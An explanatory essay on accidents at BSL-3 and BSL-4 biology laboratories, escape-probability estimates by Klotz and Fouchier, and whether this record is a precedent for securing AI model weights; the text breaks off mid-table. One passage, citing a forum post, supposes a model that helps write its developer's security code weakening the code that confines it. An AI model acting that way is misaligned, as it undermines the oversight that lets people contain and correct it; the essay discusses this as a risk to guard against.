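# Accidents at High-Containment Biology Labs as a Precedent for AI Lab Security

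## High-containment laboratories, their accidents and their oversight

Laboratories that study the most dangerous pathogens contain them with sealed rooms, filtered air and strict procedures. Even so, workers sometimes catch the diseases they study, and pathogens have occasionally escaped. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this record as a precedent, arguing that AI developers also cannot rely on physical and procedural security alone to keep sensitive research and model weights from getting out. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The strength of the precedent depends first on what the biological record contains.

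### Biosafety levels

Regulators in most countries grade laboratory containment in four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. At BSL-1, precautions may consist of little more than regular hand-washing and minimal protective equipment, according to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*. BSL-2 laboratories handle common pathogens such as *Salmonella*. They restrict access and use ventilated safety cabinets for work that could release droplets into the air.

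"High containment" means BSL-3 and BSL-4. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. To keep the pathogen inside the room, staff enter and leave through two sets of doors, and air flows inwards from the corridor. Staff do all open work with the pathogen inside a cabinet. BSL-4 is for lethal, contagious pathogens with few or no effective treatments, such as the Ebola and Lassa viruses. Staff there either wear full-body suits with their own air supply, inflated so that air leaks outwards if the suit tears, or work through gloves built into a line of closed cabinets. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* has this information for 49 BSL-4 laboratories, of which 41 use suits, seven use cabinets and one uses both.

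Some BSL-3 laboratories add extra precautions and call themselves "BSL-3+". They might make staff shower on the way out, filter the exhaust air or decontaminate the waste water. They study highly pathogenic bird flu more than any other pathogen. Researchers have also used these laboratories for experiments that make potential pandemic pathogens (pathogens that could spread widely among people and cause serious illness) more virulent or more transmissible. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, and King's College London found little or no research showing that the extra precautions make such work safe enough.

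Biosafety levels classify laboratories, while risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, classify pathogens. The two usually match, but a worker can handle a risk group 3 virus in a BSL-4 laboratory or, by mistake, in a BSL-2 one. The distinction matters below because one of the main accident reviews sorts its cases only by risk group.

### Exposure, infection, escape and outbreak

The term "lab leak" is often used for four events that differ greatly in seriousness. An exposure occurs when a worker may have come into contact with a pathogen, for example when a needle pierces a glove. Only some exposures lead to a laboratory-acquired infection, which may cause no symptoms and show up only in a routine blood test. An escape occurs when the pathogen leaves the laboratory, whether down a drain, in a parcel or inside an infected worker who goes home. An escape becomes an outbreak only if the pathogen then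 spreads. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, set the threshold for an outbreak at five cases.

Few laboratory releases lead to infections, and few of those infections spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of "releases" that US laboratories made to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of those reports involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person.

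Under the US rules, "release" covers an occupational exposure as well as a pathogen getting past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. A year with hundreds of releases can therefore have no escapes from a laboratory.

### Four accidents

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk, where workers were processing the bacterium for use in missiles. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, attribute the accident to a miscommunication about a filter that someone had removed for cleaning. The plant was a secret military site, so no civilian biosafety level applies. Manheim and Lewis report more than 100 deaths, citing the memoir of Ken Alibek, who had run the Soviet programme. Epidemiologists who later traced individual patients documented 66 deaths. The Soviet state kept the accident classified, and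 outsiders know about the programme's accidents mostly through defectors.

The Beijing infections of 2004 began when two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS, the coronavirus disease that had caused an international epidemic the year before. Manheim and Lewis put the laboratory at biosafety level 2 (BSL-2), while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) puts it at BSL-3. They may both be partly right, because by the usual account staff believed they had killed the virus, took it out of high containment and worked on it in an ordinary laboratory. The institute's monitoring does not seem to have detected the infections. According to Manheim and Lewis, the first case identified was one researcher's mother, who died. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, list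 747 exposures and 11 cases, and class the cause as a procedural error. This is the only one of the four accidents in which the disease spread between people outside the laboratory.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright site in southern England reached nearby farms, and the leak was discovered when cattle fell ill. The virus cripples livestock but hardly ever affects people. Two laboratories on the site worked with it, and one of them treated its waste water with citric acid. The site knew that this was not enough, so the water still counted as needing Category 4 containment, the strictest British grade for animal pathogens, on its way to a final disinfection stage. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the ageing pipes that carried it there. Manheim and Lewis recount that an independent review found the pipes had very likely leaked. Farmers lost herds at four locations,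 and restrictions on British meat exports lasted for months.

In June 2014, staff in a CDC BSL-3 laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues in BSL-2 laboratories, using a method that did not reliably kill the spores. About a week later, a staff member noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. Dozens of workers may have come into contact with live anthrax, but none fell ill, and the bacterium never left the building. After this and other lapses, Thomas Frieden, then the agency's director, set up internal and external advisory groups on laboratory safety. He called the lapses a symptom of "a broader problem of laboratory safety" (Muoio, 2016, *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*).

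The causes differ, but in each case the pathogen seems to have left containment by a route the laboratory used every day: an exhaust duct, a drain, or a sample that staff passed on as harmless. None of these accidents involved a torn suit or a broken door seal. Across 1,126 incidents, Dhawan and colleagues also found that inadequate inactivation of pathogens and leaks through waste water or aerosols contributed to both deaths and outbreaks.

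### What the compilations count

Nobody keeps a global register of laboratory accidents. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report them. Researchers have compiled lists from journals, news stories and released government files, and each list uses different criteria for inclusion.

Manheim and Lewis list 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016. They included cases where the pathogen could serve as a weapon or needed similar safeguards, and left out infections from clinical care. The list is not a count of laboratory escapes, because it includes deliberate acts such as the 2001 anthrax letters, several infections of cattle at a US animal disease laboratory, and some incidents in which nobody fell ill. The 1977–78 influenza spread by far the most widely, infecting millions of people with a strain that had circulated around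 1950. Human action almost certainly brought that strain back, but it is unclear whether the cause was a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or something else. If it was a laboratory accident, it is the only one on the list that spread worldwide.

Blacksell and colleagues searched for reports in English, Chinese and German and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes between 2000 and 2021. They excluded exposures that led to no infection. About half of the infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and most of those came from one American outbreak of 109 cases among students, laboratory employees and some of their children. Procedural errors account for 69% of the infections. The pathogen left the building in 12 of the 16 "escapes"; the other four include the CDC anthrax incident. In the worst escape, expired disinfectant at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, let *Brucella*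 bacteria out in 2019, and 10,528 people became infected. A follow-up by the same group, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections in reports from 2000 to 2024, though the overall pattern was similar.

Only one of the well-known compilations of laboratory infections is limited to high containment. Wurtz and colleagues published it in 2016 after surveying BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories around the world about their own infections. They found that infections had been rare in recent years and that poor practice and inattention were prominent causes. But participation was voluntary, and laboratories with embarrassing records had little reason to respond.

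The US government's figures are the most systematic. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who loses or releases one must report it. The programme's report for 2024 covers 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with approved access, and lists 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. None of the releases caused illness, and no pathogen spread beyond a laboratory.

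The total of 273 releases can mislead, because registered institutions, which have containment and inspections, reported only 83 of them. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and later discover what was in it. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 worked in unregistered laboratories.

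The programme also states that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since the programme began in 2003. Yet Manheim and Lewis list Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain. The rules exempt some weakened strains, so both statements can be true, and the number of deaths depends on which cases a compiler includes.

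### How much of the record comes from BSL-4

Only nine of the 71 entries in Manheim and Lewis's list took place in a BSL-4 laboratory or involved a virus that normally requires one, though the list does not give the biosafety level of every incident. A researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a BSL-4 facility in 2003. The Russian institute VECTOR had a Marburg infection in 1990 and a fatal Ebola needle injury in 2004. Three other incidents, in Maryland, Hamburg and Winnipeg, led to no infection. The remaining three are less clearly BSL-4 accidents. In 1978 smallpox killed a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The University of Wisconsin handled Ebola material at BSL-2 in 2005–06. A virus resembling Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever allegedly escaped from a Russian weapons programme in 1999 and killed six people.

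Manheim and Lewis looked only for dangerous pathogens, and the share is even smaller in a broader sample. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 81% of their infections to risk group 2 pathogens and 13% to risk group 3. Three people out of 309 (1%) caught a risk group 4 pathogen. The study's only risk group 4 "escape" was the 2014 discovery of old smallpox vials in a cold store at the US National Institutes of Health, which infected nobody. These shares are only a rough guide to laboratory level. The SARS case in Taiwan, for instance, counts as risk group 3 although it happened in a BSL-4 laboratory.

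BSL-4 laboratories would account for a small share of accidents even if each were as accident-prone as a BSL-3 laboratory, because there are so few of them. Their small share therefore doesn't show that they rarely have accidents. Merler and colleagues counted 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. BSL-3 laboratories number in the thousands, with 1,362 in the United States alone in 2008, though no official world total exists. Dhawan and colleagues provide better evidence, since their regressions found higher containment protective. But their data include only reported incidents, so the result suggests that accidents at higher levels less often end in death or an outbreak, without establishing whether they happen less often.

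Accident counts are more informative when they can be converted into rates, even with a crude denominator. Merler and colleagues give 10,639 US workers with approved access to select agents in 2010. If the workforce stayed that size from 2004 to 2010, and all 11 infections of that period occurred within it, the rate was about 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers a year. The biologist Lynn Klotz has tried to estimate a comparable rate for escapes, which requires the number of escapes and the number of lab-years (one laboratory operating for one year).

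Under-reporting is the other large gap, and some evidence of its size exists for lower-level laboratories. The Scientific Institute of Public Health's *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (2015) describes an anonymous survey that Belgian biosafety officials ran in 2012, covering the previous five years. Manheim and Lewis count three Belgian infections in the public record and 74 to 95 more in the survey, or at least 24 hidden infections for each known one. Of the additional infections, 19 to 26 involved pathogens that normally require BSL-3, while none of the three public cases did. The ratio may not carry over to BSL-4, since Belgium has no BSL-4 laboratory and an Ebola infection is much harder to overlook than a *Salmonella* infection. Still, the incentives against reporting that Manheim and Lewis describe apply everywhere. Workers fear blame, laboratories could lose funding, and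 governments could lose standing. Only three of the 71 incidents in Manheim and Lewis's own list appear in an earlier review of the medical literature.

Missing cases make accidents look rarer than they are. But severe accidents are the most likely to reach a journal or newspaper, so the published lists probably overstate the share of accidents that kill someone. Better reporting can also make a system look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Manheim and Lewis think that actual US incidents stayed level or fell while reports rose. Their reason is that only about 1% of recent reports involved an infection, and a growing share of those infections caused no symptoms.

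### The Global BioLabs project

Since May 2021, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University have studied where the highest-containment laboratories are and what rules govern them, rather than their past accidents. Their Global BioLabs team starts from earlier lists of laboratories, searches institutions' websites and the scientific literature, contacts the laboratories to confirm the details, and has outside experts review the results. It classifies laboratories as BSL-3+ based on their own descriptions.

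In 2021 King's College London counted 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, including those under construction or planned. By the start of 2023 it counted 69 in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Nine countries had announced 12 new ones since the COVID-19 pandemic began, mostly in Asia. It also located 57 BSL-3+ laboratories, 40 of them in Europe and North America. About three quarters of the BSL-4 laboratories with a known location (46 of 62) are in urban areas, meaning that more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles. King's College London does not appear to have published a later edition of its report.

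The 2023 edition added national scorecards for what it calls biorisk management, which combines biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and oversight of dual-use research (peaceful research that could be used to cause harm). The team drew most of its 41 measures from six international frameworks. They include whether a country has a biosafety law, a duty to report incidents or a legal requirement to vet staff. Only public, binding rules earn points. The 27 countries scored as follows.

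| Part of the scorecard | Measures | Maximum points | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 18 | 20 | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 18 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 41 | 48 | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Canada leads with 46 points out of 48 and is the only country with a high score for dual-use oversight. The United States is second with 42, but got only five of the ten dual-use points. That dual-use score predates its 2026 ban on some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities). Nine countries, including China and Russia, got no dual-use points. India, which has two BSL-4 laboratories and plans four more, scored 11 overall. Many of the countries building BSL-4 laboratories score poorly, including some that are building their first, but they still have time to pass laws before the laboratories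 open.

These scores rate national rules and cannot show how often laboratories leak. King's College London itself warns against using them to measure how rigorously a country applies its laws or how well its laboratories comply. They also don't account for laboratories whose own practice is stricter than the law. The United States ranks second of 27 countries on the scorecard but has the most escapes in the review by Blacksell and colleagues, seven out of 16. This is probably because it has many laboratories and unusually open records, since journalists and campaigners can request incident files under freedom of information law. A country with a low score and no recorded escapes may have safe laboratories, few laboratories, or no requirement to report escapes.

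## Klotz's estimates of the chance of an escape

Lynn Klotz began estimating the chance of an escape in about 2012. He is a physical biochemist and a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit. He was on the Harvard faculty in the 1970s.

According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Klotz began estimating the chance of an escape because of an announcement in September 2011. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread among mammals. H5N1 kills about 60% of people with known infections but does not spread easily between people. Fouchier's version spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Klotz's first estimate, in 2012, was a chance of perhaps 50% that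 a SARS virus or dangerous flu strain would escape from some laboratory within five and a half years. He now calls that figure out of date.

### The formula and where P comes from

Suppose every laboratory has the same chance, P, of an escape in any one year. It gets through the year without one with probability 1 − P. If laboratories and years are independent of one another, n laboratories all get through y years with probability (1 − P)^(ny). The chance of at least one escape is the remainder:

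E = 1 − (1 − P)^(ny)

An "escape" here means that a worker goes home with an undetected or unreported laboratory infection. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) uses CDC data for 2004 to 2010 to estimate P, the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory. Klotz and Sylvester counted four such infections in registered US BSL-3 laboratories. An average of 292 laboratories were registered over the seven years, for a total of 2,044 lab-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.002, or one escape per laboratory every 500 years.

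The CDC did not supply a breakdown by biosafety level, so the denominator of 292 includes BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, although all four infections occurred at BSL-3. This makes P too low, as Klotz and Sylvester point out. But the 292 are registered institutions, and one institution may run several high-containment laboratories, which makes P too high. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

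In a 2015 letter, *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz calculated E over ten years for three values of P.

| P per lab-year | Where the value comes from | E for one lab | E for 30 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | CDC data | 2% | 45% |
| 0.0002 | Klotz's guess for a BSL-3+ laboratory with rigorous safety practices | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.000001 | Fouchier's calculation for his own laboratory | 0.001% | 0.03% |

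Klotz chose 30 laboratories because a US funding pause then covered 15, and he assumed there were another 15 elsewhere. Fouchier replied that just over a handful had done this work. Their disagreement about escapes is almost entirely about P, however, because the number of laboratories affects the result much less. With six laboratories instead of 30, Klotz's P still gives an 11% chance of an escape, and Fouchier's gives 0.006%. Replacing one man's P with the other's changes the result more than a thousandfold.

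### Human error and the 2019 estimate

In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klotz (2019) attributes most of the laboratory incidents in two sets of reports to human error. In the first set, 749 incidents that institutions reported to the Federal Select Agent Program from 2009 to 2015, he attributes 594 (79%) to this cause. He obtained the second set from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) under freedom of information law. It covers 128 incidents from 2004 to 2017, of which he attributes 86 (67%) to human error.

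*Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (Klotz, 2019) reports that most of the errors in the NIH set were slips of the hand, such as needle sticks and spills. One researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a stray wrench, which knocked a plate of samples onto the bench. Klotz argues that people make such slips at every biosafety level and with every pathogen. If so, a better-designed building won't prevent them, and records from ordinary BSL-3 laboratories can be used in place of the missing records on pandemic flu.

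Klotz's percentages describe incidents, however, and most incidents infected nobody. The NIH reports contained 11 undetected or unreported infections. Investigators confirmed that human error caused three of them, but the other eight remain unexplained. Human error may well have caused many of those eight, as Klotz suspects, but there isn't enough evidence in the reports to confirm it.

Klotz estimates the chance of an escape at about 20% for ten laboratories over ten years, and at 16% over five years for the 14 institutions he had identified as making or studying flu viruses of this kind. *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, a longer manuscript by Klotz, gives the calculation for the second figure. He counted ten undetected or unreported infections in 4,067 institution-years between 2003 and 2017, which gives a yearly probability of 0.00246 per institution. Fourteen institutions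 over five years make 70 institution-years, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.00246)^70, or 0.158. Including four doubtful cases would raise the result to 21%.

The NIH reports give a much higher P, between 1.6% and 2.8%, and a five-year chance of 68% to 87%. Klotz calls the gap a mystery and relies on the lower figures. The gap is probably due partly to his denominator, which includes only the 58 institutions that had reported at least one incident and omits any that worked for years without one.

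### From an infected worker to a pandemic

Most escapes do not start a pandemic, so Klotz multiplies E by a second probability. The manuscript puts the chance that one escape seeds a pandemic at 5% to 40% and settles on 15%. For the 14 institutions over five years:

0.158 × 0.15 = 0.024, or 2.4%

The manuscript prints 2.5%. The two ends of his range would give 0.8% and 6.3%.

The 40% comes from a mathematical model in which each infected person infects 1.5 others on average. If some people infect many others while most infect nobody, more chains of infection die out early, and the chance falls to about 10%. The 5% comes from a misreading of *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a simulation study by Merler and colleagues. Klotz cites the study for a 5% to 15% chance of a pandemic, but in the study that figure is the chance that nobody detects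 the escape.

The study's actual outbreak probabilities cover a wider range. If nobody intervenes, the chance of an uncontained outbreak is about 25% when each case infects 1.1 others and more than 80% when each infects over two. If somebody notices soon enough to start quarantine, contact tracing and school closures promptly, the chance stays below 10% as long as each case infects fewer than 1.5 others.

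These models also assume that the virus would spread between people as readily as past pandemic strains, though Klotz concedes that a ferret-adapted virus might die out. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports only 148 outbreaks among the 1,126 incidents that Dhawan and colleagues compiled. But few of the pathogens in that record spread as easily as pandemic flu, so it is a poor guide to what an engineered flu virus would do.

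### Fouchier's case for his own laboratory

In a January 2015 letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier objected that historical averages ignore the safeguards in the laboratories that do this research. His staff handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and work in pairs when handling animals. They are vaccinated against H5N1, and after any suspected exposure they take an antiviral drug and go into quarantine. Using the same CDC data as Klotz, he estimated one infection per million years.

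His calculation lowers Klotz's P by a factor of about 2,000 in five steps. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby disputed each step in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's step | Lowers P by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the risk per worker, then multiply by his staff of 10 (registered institutions averaged 34) | 3.4 | Approved workers differ greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory |
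| Count only infections with viruses; the data contain none, so assume fewer than one | 4 | No infections in 2,044 lab-years is still compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044 |
| Allow for the extra safeguards | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Allow for vaccination | 2.9 | Many workers in the CDC data had vaccines too, so this counts the benefit twice |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The same double counting, and the drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure |

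The second reply is the strongest. Three in 2,044 is 0.0015, close to Klotz's P, so the absence of viral infections is weak evidence that work with viruses is safer. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, conceded that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis. He also accepted that some flu strains have no ready vaccine and that biosafety measures cannot stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus. He did not accept the CDC's 2014 accidents as evidence against him, since they infected nobody. But most exposures infect nobody. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Laboratory-Acquired Infection Risk Factors* describes a study of Canadian incidents from 2016 to 2023 that compared eight exposures that led to infection with 354 that did not.

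Lipsitch and Inglesby drew a different lesson from the CDC accidents. In all three, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or did not know what was in it, so the sending laboratory's safeguards could not protect the people who received it.

Fouchier also multiplies as though his safeguards were independent, but if an exposure goes unnoticed, neither the drugs nor the quarantine will be used. A similar problem arose in risk assessments for a US laboratory planned in Kansas to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the first official assessment implied a 70% chance of an escape leading to infection over 50 years, and that a revision cut this to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the revision, partly because the revision used overly optimistic rates of human error and mishandled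 the dependencies between failures.

Klotz also argues that the risk is too high even with Fouchier's P. If thirty laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance of an escape per year, the chance of an escape over ten years is 0.03%. Multiplying that by a 10% chance that an escape causes a pandemic, and by 140 million deaths, gives 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. This argument depends on the 10% figure. Fouchier puts the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on at about one in 100,000, since vaccination, drugs and quarantine would limit spread as well as infection. With his figure, the expected deaths fall below one. Lipsitch and Inglesby think he greatly overstates those benefits as well. They estimate that drugs and vaccination together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, while he assumes 100 times.

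### How much weight P can bear

Four infections are too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the usual statistical test, a count of four is compatible with a true P from about 0.0005 to 0.005, which gives 30 laboratories a 15% to 78% chance of an escape over ten years. Klotz's later count of ten infections gives nearly the same P, but those ten came from only seven incidents. For example, three of the infections were in researchers who caught tularaemia from a single contaminated stock in a BSL-2 laboratory in 2004. Counting incidents instead of people lowers P to 0.0017.

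Older data suggest a higher rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite three infections in 634,500 hours of work at the BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases between 1982 and 2003. That is about one infection per year for every 100 full-time workers, so a rate of 0.002 per lab-year does not look too high for ordinary BSL-3 work.

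Applying that rate to a specially protected flu laboratory is harder to justify. All ten infections in Klotz's later count were bacterial. Sam Telford, commenting beneath Klotz's supplement, objected that few of the infections listed there pass directly from person to person. A worker catching tularaemia is a safety failure but poses little danger to people outside the lab. Klotz would reply that he is measuring how often people make mistakes, which doesn't depend on the pathogen. But the chance that a mistake infects somebody surely does. That chance could be higher or lower for flu, and Klotz suggests that the tuberculosis infections in the NIH data may be a warning about airborne flu.

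P counts only infected workers, so it also excludes live samples that leave high containment after being mistaken for dead ones. Klotz cites a US government audit that found 21 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015. In one case, a Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years.

The assumption that laboratories fail independently matters less. If they share training and procedures, P might be equally likely to be 0.004 for all of them or close to zero for all of them. The average would still be 0.002, but the chance of at least one escape from 30 laboratories in ten years would fall from 45% to 35%, while the chance of several escapes would rise.

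### Gryphon Scientific's doubts

The US government commissioned its own risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. According to Undark, the firm expected one accidental infection from US influenza and coronavirus laboratories every three to 8.5 years, with a chance of about 1 in 250 (0.4%) that it would lead to a pandemic. Klotz put that chance at 15%. Using Gryphon's figure with his 16% chance of an escape would reduce the five-year pandemic risk from 2.4% to 0.06%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from the same assessment a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1%, a 50-fold range, that an accident in US research of this kind causes a pandemic.

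Gryphon doubted that anyone could estimate the absolute risk. Data on human error in laboratories were sparse, and the United States had no standard system for recording incidents and near misses. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's co-founder, told Undark that the report includes absolute figures only because they were required, and that it explains why they are a bad idea. He has more confidence in comparisons, such as which experiments add most to the risk.

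Klotz disagrees, arguing that mandatory reports to the two US agencies contain enough data to quantify human error. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), he adopts the 0.4% to stay close to Gryphon's analysis but complains that the firm "basically guesses" the probability of an escape. Both are partly right, because the reports are good enough to rule out a negligible rate for ordinary BSL-3 laboratories but contain almost nothing on the laboratories in dispute. Casagrande has since helped to collect better data. *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations* (Kim, Wyneken and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large-scale study of how often people make mistakes in routine laboratory work.

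### Screening workers, and Klotz's remedy

If the main danger is a worker whose infection goes unnoticed, regular testing should reduce it. High-containment laboratories do not normally test workers who have no symptoms. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a network of 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people, in which one worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations reached 50 infections within 100 days. A weekly test that detects 80% of infections at their peak, with isolation a day later, cut this to 20%. Five tests a week cut it to 12%. Testing more often helped more than using a more sensitive test.

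These percentages apply only once a worker is infected. Cohen and colleagues cite Klotz's 16% and 2.5% as background without testing them, and state that the literature has not established how often such infections happen. They also assume that no test gives a false positive. In practice, infections are so rare that many positive results would be false alarms, which could make a screening programme hard to sustain.

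Klotz's remedy goes further than testing. In 2014 he and Sylvester proposed "BSL-4+" laboratories in remote places for work on potential pandemic pathogens. Full-time technicians would do the experiments while scientists directed them by video link, and the technicians would quarantine after each long shift before going home. In 2015 he called for an indefinite international pause in this work until only a few such laboratories did it. The alternative was to redesign the research so that it never needs a live virus that can spread through the air. By 2019 he would also accept upgraded BSL-3 laboratories, provided that no worker leaves until it is certain they are not infected. He applies these restrictions to a very small part of pathogen research and wants most of the rest to continue without extra regulation.

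## The argument from biology labs to AI developers, premise by premise

### Who compares AI developers with biology labs

In the best-known comparison, biosafety is an example to follow. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities and were "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels.

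Anthropic has since moved away from this scheme because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels describe only the safeguards that existing models already have. The policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and it no longer mentions biosafety.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI company is less like a carmaker, which can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering pedestrians, than like a laboratory testing new pathogens. A model that helps write the company's security code might weaken the code that confines it. One commenter thought test flights were a better comparison, since a crashing plane can also hurt outsiders. The author replied that the biology example also conveys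 that a breach of containment may be irreparable. The author mainly asks companies to log all internal use of their best models and review the logs.

A third comparison concerns regulation. In *Catching bugs*, a 2023 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya examine the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses US work with dangerous pathogens. They judge that the programme has made this work safer and see it as a precedent for licensing AI developers.

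The argument that laboratory accidents show AI security to be insufficient is a reconstruction. It combines the LessWrong warning with the accident record and Klotz's estimates, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to any of these writers. It has four premises:

1. Tightly contained laboratories still have accidents, often through human error.
2. Small risks add up over many sites and years.
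3. AI developers' safeguards are no stronger than those of the laboratories.
4. Nobody can recall model weights or a research result after a leak.

The conclusion is that security must not be the only protection. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a leak could do great harm. Nobody would worry much about a leak from a BSL-1 laboratory or the leak of a weak AI model.

### Laboratory accidents and the case for containment

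The accident record supports the first premise for BSL-3 laboratories, where staff have caught infections and sent out live samples by mistake. The evidence about BSL-4 laboratories is much more limited. Human error seems to cause most incidents, but most do not lead to an infection.

The same record can also be read more favourably, as evidence that containment mostly works when a regulator enforces it. None of the releases that registered US institutions reported in 2024 made anyone ill. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also give evidence that the regulator uses its powers. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten of roughly 300 registrations. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might fall under special restrictions. Twenty did, and it refused eight of those because the experiments could have made a disease harder to control in people. Anderson-Samways and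 Acharya also interviewed three former CDC officials, who all thought the registration process was effective.

None of these figures measures accidents, and the ten suspensions also suggest that licensed laboratories sometimes commit serious violations. The programme is also weak where the stakes are highest, because it works from a list of pathogens already known to be dangerous and can miss a newly engineered one. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a major failing and prefer the Canadian system, which combines a list with a risk assessment of each project.

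Containment also only partly explains the good results. Few exposures lead to infection and few infections spread, so a laboratory can make many mistakes before one harms the public. AI developers have less margin for error, because a thief who copies all the weights has a working model. Even if developers prevented breaches as well as the best laboratories do, a larger share of their breaches could cause harm.

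The two readings of the record are compatible. A low failure rate is good enough for most pathogens, but perhaps not for one that could start a pandemic. The number of past laboratory accidents can't show whether a low failure rate is good enough for AI models.

### Adding up small risks

Klotz's arithmetic is sound, but it has less force for AI because only a few companies train the most capable models. Suppose there are five, each with a 0.2% chance per year of losing its weights. Klotz uses that figure for laboratories, and there is no particular reason to think it fits AI companies. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in ten years would be about 10%. Each company's yearly chance would have to be about 1.4% for the ten-year chance to reach 50%.

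Counting companies probably understates the problem, however, because attackers look for the weakest point. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gives the example of Chinese hackers who broke into some of the less secure companies working on the F-35 fighter jet and used that access to reach others. An AI developer likewise depends on contractors, data centres and other people's software.

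Unlike a leaking pipe, attackers also adapt and try again. The yearly chance of a theft therefore depends on how much somebody wants the model, and it could rise sharply as models improve. Klotz's formula doesn't account for this. For AI, a few determined attempts may matter more than small risks that add up slowly.

### How secure AI developers are

Whether AI developers' safeguards are weaker or stronger than those of laboratories is hard to tell, because the two fields grade protection differently. Biosafety levels depend mainly on how dangerous the pathogen is, whereas the usual scale for AI developers depends on which attackers they could keep out. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues developed that scale for the research organisation RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

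| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts |
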